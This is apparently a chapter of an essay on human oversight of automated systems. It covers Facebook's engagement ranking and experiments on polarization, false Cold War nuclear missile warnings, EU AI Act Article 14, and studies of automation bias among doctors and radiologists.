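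| Response | Points each | Party photo: responses | Party photo: points | Attack on teachers: responses | Attack on teachers: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 120 | 120 | 30 | 30 |
| Angry reaction | 5 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 60 |
| Reshare without text | 5 | 4 | 20 | 8 | 40 |
| Longer comment | 30 | 2 | 60 | 20 | 600 |
| Total | | 126 | 200 | 70 | 730 |

The attack gets barely half as many responses but more than three times as many points. Its score would be the same if all 20 comments came from teachers objecting to it.

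Facebook reduced the points when people were not close, multiplying them by 0.5 for members of the same group and by 0.3 for strangers. Even if every response to the attack came from a stranger and the photo kept its full score, the attack would still score higher, with 219 points to the photo's 200.

The company later cut the angry reaction to 1.5 points and, in the autumn of 2020, planned to cut it to zero. That change attracted a lot of attention, but it would lower the attack's score by only 60 points, because most of the score comes from comments.

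A feed of this kind learns constantly. If a man argues under one post about teachers, the program predicts that he will comment on the next one and moves it up his feed. If he does comment, the program assigns a higher probability to his commenting again. But its uncertainty is only about what he will do. The value of a comment, 30 likes, is one of the weights that make up its fixed goal. Only Facebook's staff could change those weights, which they did several times.

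### What Facebook's staff noticed

The first warnings came within a year. In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, told Facebook that his company's most divisive posts were spreading best and that his staff felt pressure to make more of them. That November, a Facebook researcher found that posts linking to BuzzFeed or any of 13 other publishers got more clicks when they drew negative comments.

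Political parties complained too. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had led the party to shift its posts from 50 percent negative to 80 percent. This is weak evidence by itself, since a party has a reason to blame Facebook for its own tone, but Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Spain, Taiwan and India.

Facebook had tested the new measure three times on a subset of users before launching it. The tests could show how users responded but were unlikely to show how publishers and political parties would adapt, because they had little reason to rewrite their posts for a ranking that only a few of their followers saw. Staged release is therefore unlikely to catch harm that comes from people adapting to a tool once it is widely used.

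Staff proposed several remedies. In the spring of 2020, Facebook reduced the boost for posts that people were likely to share down long chains, but only for posts about civic life and health. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, asked Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, to extend the change to other posts. Hagey and Horwitz quote her note of his position, in which "MSI" refers to the feed's measure, meaningful social interactions: "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

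Zuckerberg had a financial reason to be cautious, because Facebook earned nearly all of its $86 billion revenue in 2020 by selling its users' attention to advertisers. The company also denied that a ranking change could be the source of the world's divisions, pointing out that some had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. In August 2021 it announced it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts.

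### Turning the ranking off

Researchers have changed what people see in their feeds to test whether ranking by engagement makes them more hostile to their political opponents, a question internal memos cannot settle. Most of these researchers measure affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel about their own party and about the other one.

The best-known experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election, when academics worked with Meta, which owns both. They published the first results in 2023. One experiment replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one, another removed reshared posts, and a third reduced posts from politically like-minded sources. The researchers found no effect on polarization or other political attitudes in any of the three, over periods of up to three months. The chronological feed changed how much political content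 people saw and led them to use the platforms less.

A study of Twitter from the same period seems to support the opposite conclusion. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 users in February 2023. For each user, the researchers collected the first ten tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement ranking and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all of these tweets in random order.

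The tweets the ranking selected expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations, which is roughly the distance from the median to the 68th percentile. They also expressed more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24 standard deviations, and left readers feeling worse about that side. Readers liked the ranking's selections very slightly more overall, but they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. So engagement was a poor guide to which political posts people said they wanted.

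Both results can be true. The Twitter study measured how people felt immediately after each tweet, whereas the Meta experiments asked about their attitudes weeks or months later. A feed could annoy people every day without changing their opinion of the other party much.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, offer another explanation for the Meta results. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X (formerly Twitter) to a ranked or a chronological feed for about seven weeks. Some users had to switch feeds and others kept the one they had, so the researchers could measure the effect of turning the ranking on separately from the effect of turning it off.

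Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved people's views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 25 percent of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Turning the ranking off had no measurable effect on political views.

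The difference seems to come from the accounts people follow. Users new to the ranked feed began following more conservative activists. People who turned the ranking off kept following the same accounts, so they still saw their posts. This may be why turning off the ranking at Meta appeared to have no effect, since the people in that experiment had already been using it.

Other explanations are possible. People who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment may respond differently to political posts, although adjusting for age, education and similar characteristics didn't remove the difference. The conservative shift may also reflect choices particular to X, so it isn't clear how much of the shift came from ranking by engagement. Like the Meta researchers, Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on affective polarization.

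### Changing what the ranking rewards

Other experiments keep a ranked feed but change which posts come first. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment, published in *Science* in 2025, with 1,256 users of X during the 2024 presidential campaign. The researchers didn't need X's permission because participants installed a browser extension that reordered the feed before it appeared on screen.

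A language model scored each political post for eight kinds of content, including hostility towards the other party and support for undemocratic practices. A post with at least four of these counted as hostile. After three days with the ordinary feed, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others. Each group had its own control group, and the changes lasted a week.

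People who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group did, on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder than theirs did. The researchers compare each shift to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. The estimates are imprecise, and the first effect could plausibly be anything from almost zero to 4 degrees. People were also less angry while scrolling when they saw fewer hostile posts and angrier when they saw more, but the survey afterwards did not detect these differences. About three-quarters of participants said they noticed no effect on their experience.

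People's use of X did not change significantly in the experiment. Hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones, although political posts in general got more than other posts. Engagement ranking might therefore spread hostility mainly by promoting politics, whereas in the earlier Twitter study the ranking selected angrier and more hostile tweets. The owners' priorities and the ranking rules had changed between the two studies, so the findings may describe different systems.

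*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X at once. Its 9,386 participants used a similar extension for up to six months around the 2024 election. One ranking moved compassionate and curious posts up and insults down. Another added news from 95 outlets with varied politics.

Across the five rankings, the gap between people's feelings about the two parties shrank by an average of 1.5 degrees. Two of the rankings had a statistically significant effect on polarization individually. The rankings had no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence. The extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones, so the effect of changing a whole platform could be larger.

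Northwestern University (2026) describes an experiment by William Brady and colleagues on Bluesky, a network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. They gave each of 2,000 Democrats and Republicans one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One ranked posts by engagement, one was chronological, and the third gave less prominence to the politically extreme accounts that engagement ranking usually promotes, without judging the content of posts. The engagement feed showed people more divisive content and made them worse at judging what was normal among other users.

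Jason Burton and colleagues ran a more controlled test with 1,000 Americans, half liberal and half conservative. Participants gave their beliefs on six topics, saw a feed of three posts and then answered again. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users*, posts that a person's own political side had approved led to the most polarized and least accurate beliefs, yet readers rated those posts as more insightful. Because the feed was so short, the experiment is better evidence of how the posts influence people than of how large the effect is in daily life.

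### Do people like the alternatives?

The experiments had conflicting results on this. Burton's participants preferred the feed that misled them. Participants in the five-ranking experiment reported slightly worse experiences than people with ordinary feeds. Brady's participants were happy with both alternatives to the engagement feed.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from how the alternatives worked. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, the drop in satisfaction came mainly from two rankings, one that added news and one that added politically surprising posts. Both showed people posts from accounts they did not follow. The ranking that moved compassionate posts up and insults down reduced polarization without a significant drop in satisfaction.

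What people say they want is also a substitute measure, at least if the aim is a less hostile public debate. When Milli and colleagues reordered each person's tweets by how much that person valued them, anger and partisanship fell, but mostly because people had removed tweets by their political opponents. Hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same. A version that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets did better, but it relied on the researchers' view of what a good feed should contain.

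The measured effects on polarization are small, around 2 degrees out of 100, and on their own would make a weak case against engagement ranking. But each experiment changed the feeds of a few thousand people while publishers and politicians kept writing for the existing ranking. If the Polish party's account is typical, much of the ranking's effect comes from changes in what publishers and politicians write, which these experiments could not measure.

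### Why the hospital score was easier to correct

The hospital error could be clearly tested because everyone agreed that the extra help was for patients with serious health needs, and medical records showed who they were. The researchers could therefore show that the target was wrong, and the maker could confirm it. The researchers still needed luck to get the data, because companies usually keep such programs secret and few outsiders get both the scores and the patients' records.

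There is no such agreement about what a feed is for. Engagement is a poor substitute for users' well-being or a healthy democracy, but a fairly good one for advertising revenue. The feed that promotes the attack on teachers may have no instruction error from an advertiser's point of view.

Facebook's staff recognised the harm within a year, and the company could have changed the weights at any time. But as with Robodebt, the people who could correct the tool benefited from leaving it alone. They may have overestimated how much revenue a correction would lose. The five alternative rankings reduced active use of Facebook by an average of only 0.37 minutes a day and increased use of X by 0.32 minutes. Across billions of users, though, 0.37 minutes a day is a lot of advertising, so a company might reasonably hesitate.

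Users can also oversee a feed, since they can stop following an account or leave. But the feed influences the choices anyone would use to judge it. Obermeyer and colleagues could check that the extra care had not greatly changed the health measures they used to test the score. Separating a feed's influence from its users' preferences is much harder. In the X experiment, 76 percent of participants were already using the ranked feed when the study began, and the researchers could not observe whom those people would have followed without it.

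## False warnings of nuclear attack, 1979 to 1983

Unlike a social media feed, which does small amounts of harm many times, a nuclear warning system could do almost all of its harm through a single irreversible error. Perhaps the best-known successes of human oversight came between 1979 and 1983, when American and Soviet computers reported missile attacks that were not happening and people recognised the reports as false within minutes.

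The computers only compared signals with fixed rules for what a missile launch looks like and passed the results to officers. Unlike the war machine that Wiener imagined, they could not attack anyone, so a computer's mistake could cause a war only if people believed it.

### Training data on the live screens

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), run jointly by the United States and Canada, collected satellite and radar data at its headquarters in Colorado. It sent its findings to other command posts, including those of the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the American bombers and land-based missiles.

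On 9 November 1979, warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified records. Ten fighters took off, and the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war took off without him aboard. Missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015). Six minutes later, the satellites had still not confirmed an attack, and the officers concluded that the alarm was false.

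The missiles came from a simulation. GAO's *NORAD’s Missile Warning System* (1981), a review by Congress's auditors, found that test data had accidentally entered the live warning computers. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion, because NORAD was testing the software on its own warning computers when the data somehow reached the live display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce exactly how it happened. NORAD then built a separate test centre for $16 million. (Knight Capital's leftover drill data caused a similar error in 2011.)

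Soviet missiles would have taken about 30 minutes to arrive, but the president would have had only three to seven minutes to order retaliation. Robert Gates, later the defense secretary, wrote in his memoirs that Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, was told by phone that 250 missiles were coming, and then that there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. A minute before he meant to call President Carter, he learned that other warning systems showed no launches. The archive's 2012 account links this story to the November alarm, but the details are uncertain because Gates heard it second-hand and his numbers do not match the 1,400 missiles on the screens.

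### A faulty chip in June 1980

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These had the same format as a report of a real attack, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. On 3 June 1980 a 46-cent chip failed and began replacing some of the zeros with twos.

The fullest public account is *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980). At about 2:26 a.m., SAC's screen showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later many more. SAC's staff phoned NORAD, which had detected nothing. SAC still sent its bomber crews to start their planes' engines, because the duty officer had instructions to do so at any sign of attack. The screen cleared, then showed missiles launched from land. Later the Pentagon's screen showed missiles launched from submarines.

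Officers at all the command posts decided within minutes that the data were wrong. The satellites and radars showed no missiles, the numbers did not follow the sequence of a real attack, and the command posts were seeing different attacks.

The response procedures continued after the officers had stopped believing the alarm. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior commanders, to close the incident, but this also set off preparations for an attack. A flying command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. Three days later, NORAD ran the same equipment to find the fault and produced another false warning, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

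NORAD had been unable to see what it was sending to the other command posts, so it added a display for this. It also changed the test messages so that they no longer resembled attack reports. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's reports with data directly from the sensors before alerting the bombers. These were sensible repairs, but in 1985 the GAO found that false reports had not stopped.

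### Petrov's five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a bunker near Moscow that received data from Oko, a new Soviet satellite system for detecting American missile launches. A siren sounded and a screen indicated a launch. The system rated the alert's reliability as "highest", and within minutes it indicated four more launches.

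Petrov told the BBC in *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) that he phoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction. He put the odds of a real attack at 50–50 and was sure the alarm was false only 23 minutes later, when no missiles had landed. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he gave two main reasons for his decision: his briefings had said an American attack would be massive, and the ground radars showed nothing. He also knew the satellite system had flaws, since he worked on its software.

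The satellite's sensors had probably registered sunlight as rocket flames. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2001), in *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, calculated that the satellite, the missile base in Montana and the sun were in line when the alarm sounded, which means high clouds could have reflected sunlight towards the satellite. They called this a guess, but Petrov told TIME (*Stanislav Petrov, Russian Who Averted Nuclear War*, 2017) that a six-month investigation had reached the same conclusion.

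Yuri Votintsev, who had commanded the Soviet missile defence forces, disclosed the alarm in the early 1990s, so Petrov is not the only source for it. Accounts of what Petrov saw, thought and said in the bunker come mostly from interviews he gave years later, which differ in places. He told TIME that he didn't want to be responsible for starting a third world war. But in The Times of Israel's *I realized that I had to make some kind of decision*, he says he had no time to think about that and was only judging how reliable the computer's information was. Estimates of how long he had to decide, or took, range from under five minutes to ten.

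Soviet radars could detect warheads only once they had risen above the horizon, about 15 minutes before impact. If Petrov decided within five minutes, the radars would have shown nothing even in a real attack, so the lack of radar confirmation would not have been evidence that the alarm was false. His decision would then have rested mainly on the small number of missiles and his distrust of the system.

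Petrov also probably did not prevent a war single-handedly. Soviet forces planned mainly to absorb an attack and then strike back, although the BBC describes immediate retaliation as Soviet protocol. The alert seems to have reached the General Staff automatically, and several layers of command above Petrov would have assessed it. A launch based on one satellite's data seems unlikely, though Petrov could not count on his superiors to catch the error.

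### Why most alarms about rare events are false

Even a very accurate detector gives mostly false alarms if the event it looks for is rare enough. The chance that an alarm is real follows from Bayes' rule:

chance of attack given an alarm = (p × d) ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the chance of an attack on a given day, d is the chance that the detector catches a real attack, and f is the chance of a false alarm on a day without an attack.

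Suppose a real attack comes on 1 day in 100,000, and a detector catches 99 percent of attacks but gives a false alarm on 1 peaceful day in 1,000. Over 10 million days, the detector would catch 99 of 100 attacks and give about 10,000 false alarms. Only about 1 alarm in 100 would be real, even though the detector would be right on 99.9 percent of days.

A second sensor that is just as accurate and makes its mistakes independently would also detect 98 of the 99 attacks, but it would repeat only about 10 of the 10,000 false alarms. If both sensors gave an alarm, the chance of a real attack would rise to 98 in 108, or 91 percent. The table also shows the results for a tense period in which an attack is 100 times more likely.

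| Evidence | Chance of a real attack in quiet times | Chance of a real attack in a tense period |
|---|---|---|
| The first sensor gives an alarm | 1% | 50% |
| An independent second sensor agrees | 91% | 99.9% |
| An independent second sensor shows nothing | 0.01% | 1% |
| The second sensor agrees, but repeats a tenth of the first one's false alarms | 9% | 91% |

Even a modest overlap in the sensors' mistakes removes most of the benefit of a second sensor in quiet times. If the second sensor only repeated the first, its agreement would add no evidence. In November 1979 the false attack appeared at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon at the same time, which may have made it look more credible, but all three displays had the same source. Spare computers that received the same CrowdStrike file as the main ones were not independent backups either.

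The American warning system used two kinds of sensor so that a reflection that caused a false alarm in one was unlikely to cause one in the other. Satellites detected the heat of a rocket motor, and radars tracked the missile itself. The Soviet Union apparently took a similar step in 1984, when it began using an extra satellite that viewed the American missile fields from a very different angle.

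False alarms were common. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 conferences about possible threats to North America between January 1979 and June 1980, or about two a week. None involved a real attack. The designers accepted false alarms because a detector that ignored doubtful signals might miss a real launch.

### What officers knew about a first strike

A country that starts a nuclear war has to destroy most of the enemy's missiles before the enemy can use them. Five American missiles would have left almost the whole Soviet arsenal intact. Petrov could reason this way because he knew the purpose of an attack. The satellite system could identify a launch by its light, but it had no rule for judging whether that launch made sense as the start of a war. In June 1980, American officers likewise knew the order in which their sensors should detect an attack, and the numbers on their screens did not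 fit that pattern.

Engineers could have put some of this knowledge into the program, for example by having it ignore attacks of fewer than 100 missiles. But then it would miss an accidental launch or a small attack, and an enemy who learned the rule could exploit it. Petrov could treat a warning of only five missiles as a reason for doubt without applying the same rule every time.

Such knowledge would not have helped much in November 1979. The simulation showed what its designers thought a real Soviet attack would look like. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) notes that it had the signatures of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and missiles. An officer with only that screen and a good understanding of nuclear strategy would have had every reason to believe it, so the officers had to check the satellites directly.

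Human oversight therefore depends on evidence that does not come through the tool. The Citigroup trader had such evidence, but the crew of Lion Air flight 610 had very little. An overseer who sees only the tool's output can judge only whether it is plausible, and will miss plausible errors.

### How much the record can reassure

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the system as a whole had worked in June 1980, because people had corrected the machine's error. Defense Secretary Harold Brown warned Carter to expect more false alerts but assured him there was "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken".

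Three correct decisions are weak support for that much confidence. Officers with a one in five chance of misjudging a serious alarm would still get three in a row right about half the time. The surviving record would also consist mostly of good decisions whether the chance of disaster was tiny or large, because a false alarm that led to nuclear war would probably have left few survivors and no auditors' report.

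Circumstances also helped. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his criticism, the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan argued that officials might have gone further if a false alert had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. Such a coincidence was quite possible. On 15 March 1980, less than three months before the chip failed, Soviet forces fired four missiles from submarines in a training exercise, and one appeared to be heading for the United States. If they had fired them during the June alarm, the sensors would have shown real missiles.

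An alert on one side could also have alarmed the other. In 1980, journalists asked whether Soviet officers might see American planes preparing for war and respond, and a defense official could not rule it out. By 1983 Soviet leaders feared a Western first strike under cover of a NATO exercise, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2018). Such fear makes people give more weight to any alarm, perhaps even when the real danger has not increased.

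Newer weapons were also reducing the time available to check a warning. In 1983 the United States was preparing to deploy Pershing II missiles in Europe. They could hit targets in the western Soviet Union in as little as eight minutes, according to The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War*. A check that took six minutes, as in November 1979, would have left two minutes to decide. William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, once received a false report of a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* quotes him wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

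People also make fatal mistakes that don't involve computers. Three weeks before Petrov's alarm, a Soviet jet mistakenly shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board. Petrov believed that another officer on his shift would have passed the alarm on as real, because his colleagues were career soldiers trained to obey orders. If he was right, the safeguard was one man's temperament and civilian education, and it depended on his being on duty.

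Automatic retaliation is still unattractive. In the 1980s the Soviet Union developed Perimeter, a system that could order a semi-automatic strike if leaders were out of contact and nuclear bombs had gone off. A few officers in a deep bunker remained as the last step. By waiting for explosions, the system avoided the kind of false alarm Petrov faced, but it left very few people to catch any other mistake.

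### Promises to keep people in control

On 16 November 2024, China and the United States affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, adopted on 1 December 2025, quotes this statement and a broader commitment by France and Britain to keep people involved in "all actions critical to informing and executing" such decisions.

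The word "informing" matters because in all three false alarms people already controlled the decision to launch, and the errors were in the information they received. A government could fully keep the American and Chinese promise while its president had three minutes to act on information that nobody could check. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, many experts fear that AI could allow false or corrupted data to "poison" nuclear decisions. False data reached the warning screens in 1979 without any AI, but an AI system's sophisticated assessment might be harder to question than a row of twos.

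The resolution demands human control and oversight of the whole system of nuclear command and communications, and urges nuclear states to publish policies for putting this into practice. It expresses concern about shorter decision times but sets no minimum, and it does not call for independent sensors. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that every nuclear weapons state either opposed the resolution or abstained, so China must have abstained.

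ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. Such a channel could help during a false alarm if it let one side quickly ask the other what was happening.

Two months later Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This covers more than nuclear weapons, but "involved" is weaker than "control". Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

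At a UN conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 countries that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to WSB Radio's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

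## Human approval of machine decisions: the European rule, experiments and the Minab strike

The governments that promise to keep people in control of nuclear weapons have not said what those people must be able to do. For civilian AI, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of some tools and lists the abilities an overseer needs.

### What Article 14 requires

The article applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes two ways a system can qualify. It can be a product that EU safety law already regulates, or a safety component of one. It can also qualify if its maker intends it for one of eight listed areas, which include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review.

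The article would not cover several tools with a bad record. Ranking social media posts is not on the list, and the Act exempts military systems. The Act's preamble also says the Act should not cover programs that only carry out rules written by people. That would probably exempt Knight's router and Robodebt's income averaging, a bad rule applied to 433,000 people. The Act may still require oversight of a program that learned from data how to assess benefit claims.

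For the systems it does cover, the European Commission's *Article 14* says that overseers must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected results
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

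The words "in a safe state" are important because stopping can itself be dangerous. The computers that received CrowdStrike's bad file stopped, which was not safe for hospitals that relied on them.

As an extra check on systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can waive this check for police, border, migration and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate, though a false match could do a lot of harm in this work.

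The article requires only awareness of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* examines how the Act divides responsibility between the companies that provide a system and the organisations that use it. The provider has to make awareness possible, but it cannot control how many cases a manager gives each reviewer or what happens to reviewers who often disagree with the machine. The Act separately requires the organisations using a system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it sets no minimum time per case and no test of whether the overseers catch errors.

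These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments that took effect six days earlier postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems that form part of regulated products.

By then, AI agents may do much of the work that the Act's drafters expected simpler systems to do. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the oversight rules suit agents poorly, because people use agents to avoid supervising every step. They describe a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran an office vending machine. It sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked, and had lost money by the end of the month. A person approving each sale might have allowed most of them, because a single discount is normal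 for a shop.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an article about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they understand, she wrote, and leave people the rest, mostly rare failures that nobody knew how to plan for. Operators who run a plant by hand get daily practice, but once the plant is automatic they mostly watch, and their skills fade. When something goes wrong, they have to take over in unusually difficult conditions.

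Watching a machine is also hard. Bainbridge cited research showing that even a motivated person cannot effectively watch a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. If a computer decides faster than a person can, or weighs more information, the person cannot check a decision by working through it and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice. Her suggestions included letting operators take manual control for a short time in each shift and training them on simulators, but she pointed out that a simulator cannot reproduce a fault nobody has foreseen.

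A recent study of doctors seems to show the loss of skill that Bainbridge expected. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In examinations done without the AI, experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients in the three months before the centres adopted it, and in 22.4 percent in the three months after. If the AI caused the drop, it did so within months, but this was not a randomised experiment, so the patients or the workload may have changed as well.

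### Green's objection to oversight policies

Ben Green, a researcher on the politics of algorithms, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he argued that the evidence suggests people cannot do what the policies ask of them. He also argued that the promise of human review makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, while shifting the blame for mistakes from the agency and its supplier to the staff member who approved the decision.

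Green proposed that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its oversight plan works, rather than simply remove the reviewers. He also wanted the public to be able to review the case before the agency goes ahead. Practitioners have similar worries. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from an association of privacy professionals, quotes a specialist complaining that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea".

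A poor check on a program is better than none if the agency would use the program just as much either way. Suppose the program makes 100 serious errors a month and reviewers catch 30 of them. Without reviewers, those 30 would get through too. But Green's second point is that having reviewers can lead the agency to use the program more. If the agency uses it twice as much and reviewers still catch 30% of the errors, 140 of 200 will get through, compared with 100 if the agency had not expanded its use and had hired no reviewers.

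Another answer is that people defer to machines less than Green's argument assumes. In three Dutch experiments, some with civil servants, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) found that participants followed an algorithm's advice no more readily than the same advice from a human expert. This is only partly reassuring, since people can also trust human experts too much.

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz and colleagues (2024) accept that oversight often fails and ask what would make it work. They say an overseer needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, enough self-control to act on them, and suitable intentions. Robodebt lacked the last of these, which is easy to overlook.

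Green's first claim, that people can't do the job, seems too strong as a general rule. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. But where the people alone were better than the AI, the combination tended to beat both. This is a problem for oversight, because organisations usually automate a task when they think the machine is better at it, and a person adds least in those cases.

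### Whether reviewers catch the errors

In one of the clearest tests, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly made by an AI system. The first ten ratings were right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the other 40 were deliberately wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct rating.

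| Radiologists | When the advice was right | When the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience made little difference when the advice was right, so an employer who looked only at overall accuracy might see little reason to pay for senior staff. It mattered much more when the advice was wrong, but even the most experienced group, which had only five people, missed more than half of the errors. The system was wrong 30 percent of the time, which should have made participants more suspicious of it than they would be of a real one.

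Training people about AI does not seem to solve this. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken 20 hours of training in using AI. Each diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model, and for half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases. These doctors scored about 73 percent on average, compared with about 85 percent for the others. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, the doctors lost about 23 points on each. The training must have made them aware that AI makes mistakes, and Article 14 calls only for awareness when it comes to automation bias.

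The effect was smaller when experts made their own estimates first. In an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues (2025), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, once alone and once with AI advice. The advice improved their estimates overall, but the experiment found a 7 percent rate of automation bias, counting cases in which an expert gave up a correct estimate because of wrong advice. Time pressure did not make this more common, though it seemed to make the resulting mistakes worse. The tasks and measures differed from those behind the mammogram results, so the figures are not directly comparable, but an expert who has already made an estimate can at least compare the advice with it.

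The design of the reviewer's job can also discourage people from looking for errors. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 participants to check an AI system's suggestions in an annotation task. Participants who had to supply a correction whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong accepted more wrong suggestions, presumably because agreeing was less work. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it. Employers might therefore do better to choose sceptical reviewers over enthusiastic ones, although a reviewer who rejected everything would not be useful.

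Oversight has also worked in practice. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who take reports of child abuse and neglect see a computer's risk score for each case. A technical fault made some of the scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even if overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Besides the score, staff had the caller's account and could look up the family's records.

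The largest success is in breast cancer screening in Sweden. The MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI marked suspicious areas and scored each woman's risk. Two radiologists read the images with the highest scores and one read the rest. Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported in *The Lancet* that screening with AI caught 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it, and that false alarms were equally rare in both groups. An earlier report from the trial found that AI reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44 percent.

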